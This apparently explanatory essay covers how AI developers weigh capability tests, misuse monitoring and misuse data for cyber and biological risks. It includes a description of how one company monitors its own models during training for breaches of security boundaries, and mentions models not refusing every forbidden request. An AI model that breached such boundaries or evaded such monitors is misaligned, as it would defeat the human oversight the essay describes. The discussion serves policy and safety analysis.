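OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports further steps, including a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run of that type. OpenAI took these steps in response to both the test and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

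The harm such decisions prevent is harder to estimate. The attackers Anthropic had caught by August 2026 used models weaker than its best, so withholding the best one would not have stopped them. A delay mainly protects people from attacks that need the new model, and only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

A test is most valuable when the company doesn't know how it will turn out. A few years ago, a company could have assumed without testing that its model couldn't break into many well-protected systems on its own. With a stronger successor to Astra, it could probably assume that the model can. The company would then learn more by testing its safeguards, since even Astra did not refuse every forbidden request.

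OpenAI's caution also affects the second factor in the rule. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that policy, a test can change the decision by ruling the danger out. As models improve, cheap tests can no longer rule it out, so the company needs more expensive evidence, such as trials with experts.

### Biological weapons

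Hacking and fraud produce thousands of small cases to learn from each year, but biological weapons don't. A company that underestimates a model's hacking ability may find out when card numbers are stolen, whereas the first clear sign that it underestimated a model's ability to help make biological weapons could be an epidemic.

This explains the wide range in the table, which assumes a disaster costing $1 trillion and an increase in its yearly probability of between 0.001 and 1 percentage point. A $10 million test would be worth running if AI added more than 0.01 points. No record of past attacks could show whether the actual increase is above that threshold.

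Some of the missing evidence has to come from tests. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and tests whether a model can provide sensitive information or help with laboratory problems. A model reaches OpenAI's first threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would.

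These tests could still mislead, because a model that answers questions well may not help a novice in a laboratory. Even the virus trial described earlier could not rule out a large benefit from AI. Clear answers are therefore hardest to get in biology, the field where testing is also hardest to replace.

Google deals with part of this problem by setting a second, lower threshold for biological and similar weapons, to catch models that pose a material risk of significant but not severe harm. It has no second threshold for hacking, which makes sense if smaller attacks will show up in ordinary crime records anyway.

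### Keeping tests on rare, severe harm

One proposal is to leave the tests as they are and accept that they reveal little about everyday crime. The main reason, given in a note in OpenAI's framework, is that although past experience is an important guide to existing risks, a new kind of severe risk may warrant significant safeguards against harm that has never happened.

Testing properly is expensive. Criminals may work hard to get the most out of a model, so OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse and gives them the best available tools. It still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Acting on the results can cost more than the tests. OpenAI says securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays".

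A threshold also does little good if the company hasn't decided what to do when a model reaches it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do at the highest level. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level for hacking about 16 months later, so OpenAI had to settle the details while a powerful model was already in development.

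Outsiders have limited ways to check any of this. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement and calls its new governance section thin. Williams and Freund welcome the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026, but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

The plan also depends on someone else dealing with ordinary harm. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers less severe risks. At xAI, even perfect tests for biological weapons would not have protected the women in Grok's pictures.

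### Monitoring misuse and repairing ordinary defences

Another proposal would shift effort from testing before release to monitoring what people actually do and fixing the weaknesses that attackers keep using. OpenAI already favours monitoring over pre-release testing when the risk is manipulation. Fixing common weaknesses is clearly attractive because some fixes work against any attacker. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, for example, makes a stolen password less useful whether the thief is a teenager or an AI agent.

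Monitoring can be expensive. When OpenAI monitors its own models in training and evaluation, detectors that use little computing check the models' internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors. Monitoring customers could cost more or less, and it also means inspecting private conversations.

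Monitoring has two larger gaps. First, a company can't see what criminals do with an open model on their own computers, or how people would misuse a model it hasn't released. Second, even when monitoring works, it often detects harm after it has started. Banning a scammer after the tenth victim can still protect the next hundred, but a company might not get a similar chance to limit the harm from a biological attack.

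Money saved on tests also wouldn't automatically reach the people who need better defences. AI companies pay for their own tests, while hospitals, retailers and banks pay to secure their own systems. If OpenAI cancelled a biology trial, the savings wouldn't go to training help-desk staff at those organisations. A government does have to choose between spending public money on tests and on defences, and for fraud and routine break-ins, strengthening defences would probably do more good.

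### Using misuse data to choose tests

A third proposal is to use records of real misuse to help choose tests. Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts is one detailed attempt to rank such records, and it combines signals of threat, AI's contribution and impact.

Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of these is zero, so is the risk, because the attack will fail. Guru and colleagues add their signals instead, so that a case still stands out when one of them is missing. The difference shows up in three invented cases, each scored from 0 to 100 on equally weighted signals:

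| Case | Threat | AI's contribution | Impact | Average | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who accidentally makes a self-spreading attack | 0 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with working malware but no known victim | 90 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with moderate skill, help and success | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |

Multiplying the signals would hide the first two cases. Adding them keeps those cases visible but gives all three the same total, even though they call for different tests. The first suggests testing whether beginners can get dangerous code without meaning to, and the second whether the malware gets past security software. A company choosing tests would therefore need to look at the separate signals as well as the total.

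The score can't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether it mostly measured technical skill. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match, and leaving skill out hardly changed the ranking of accounts. A company that watched only for expert hackers would therefore miss many of the users who worried Anthropic most. But this doesn't show that high-scoring users did more damage. Testing that would require following up the cases and comparing the scores with victims' losses.

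The data are still useful for choosing tests. The scores support testing work inside networks that attackers have already entered, whereas a simple count of requests would favour more malware tests. In the top-scoring case, the spying campaign of 2025, the operators had built software that let an agent link techniques together and choose its next step, an ability missing from the standard catalogue of hacking techniques. A good test would therefore give a model a whole operation to complete, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its simulated networks.

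Choosing tests based on recorded misuse takes little extra work for a company that already investigates misuse, but it overlooks any misuse the company failed to record. It is also slow, because attackers have to adopt an ability, the company has to catch them, and analysts have to notice the pattern before the ability becomes a priority for testing. If a company divided its testing budget in proportion to recorded misuse, biological weapons would get almost nothing until someone had used one.

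Besides using these data, Anthropic studied the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available, when there was little misuse of it to learn from.
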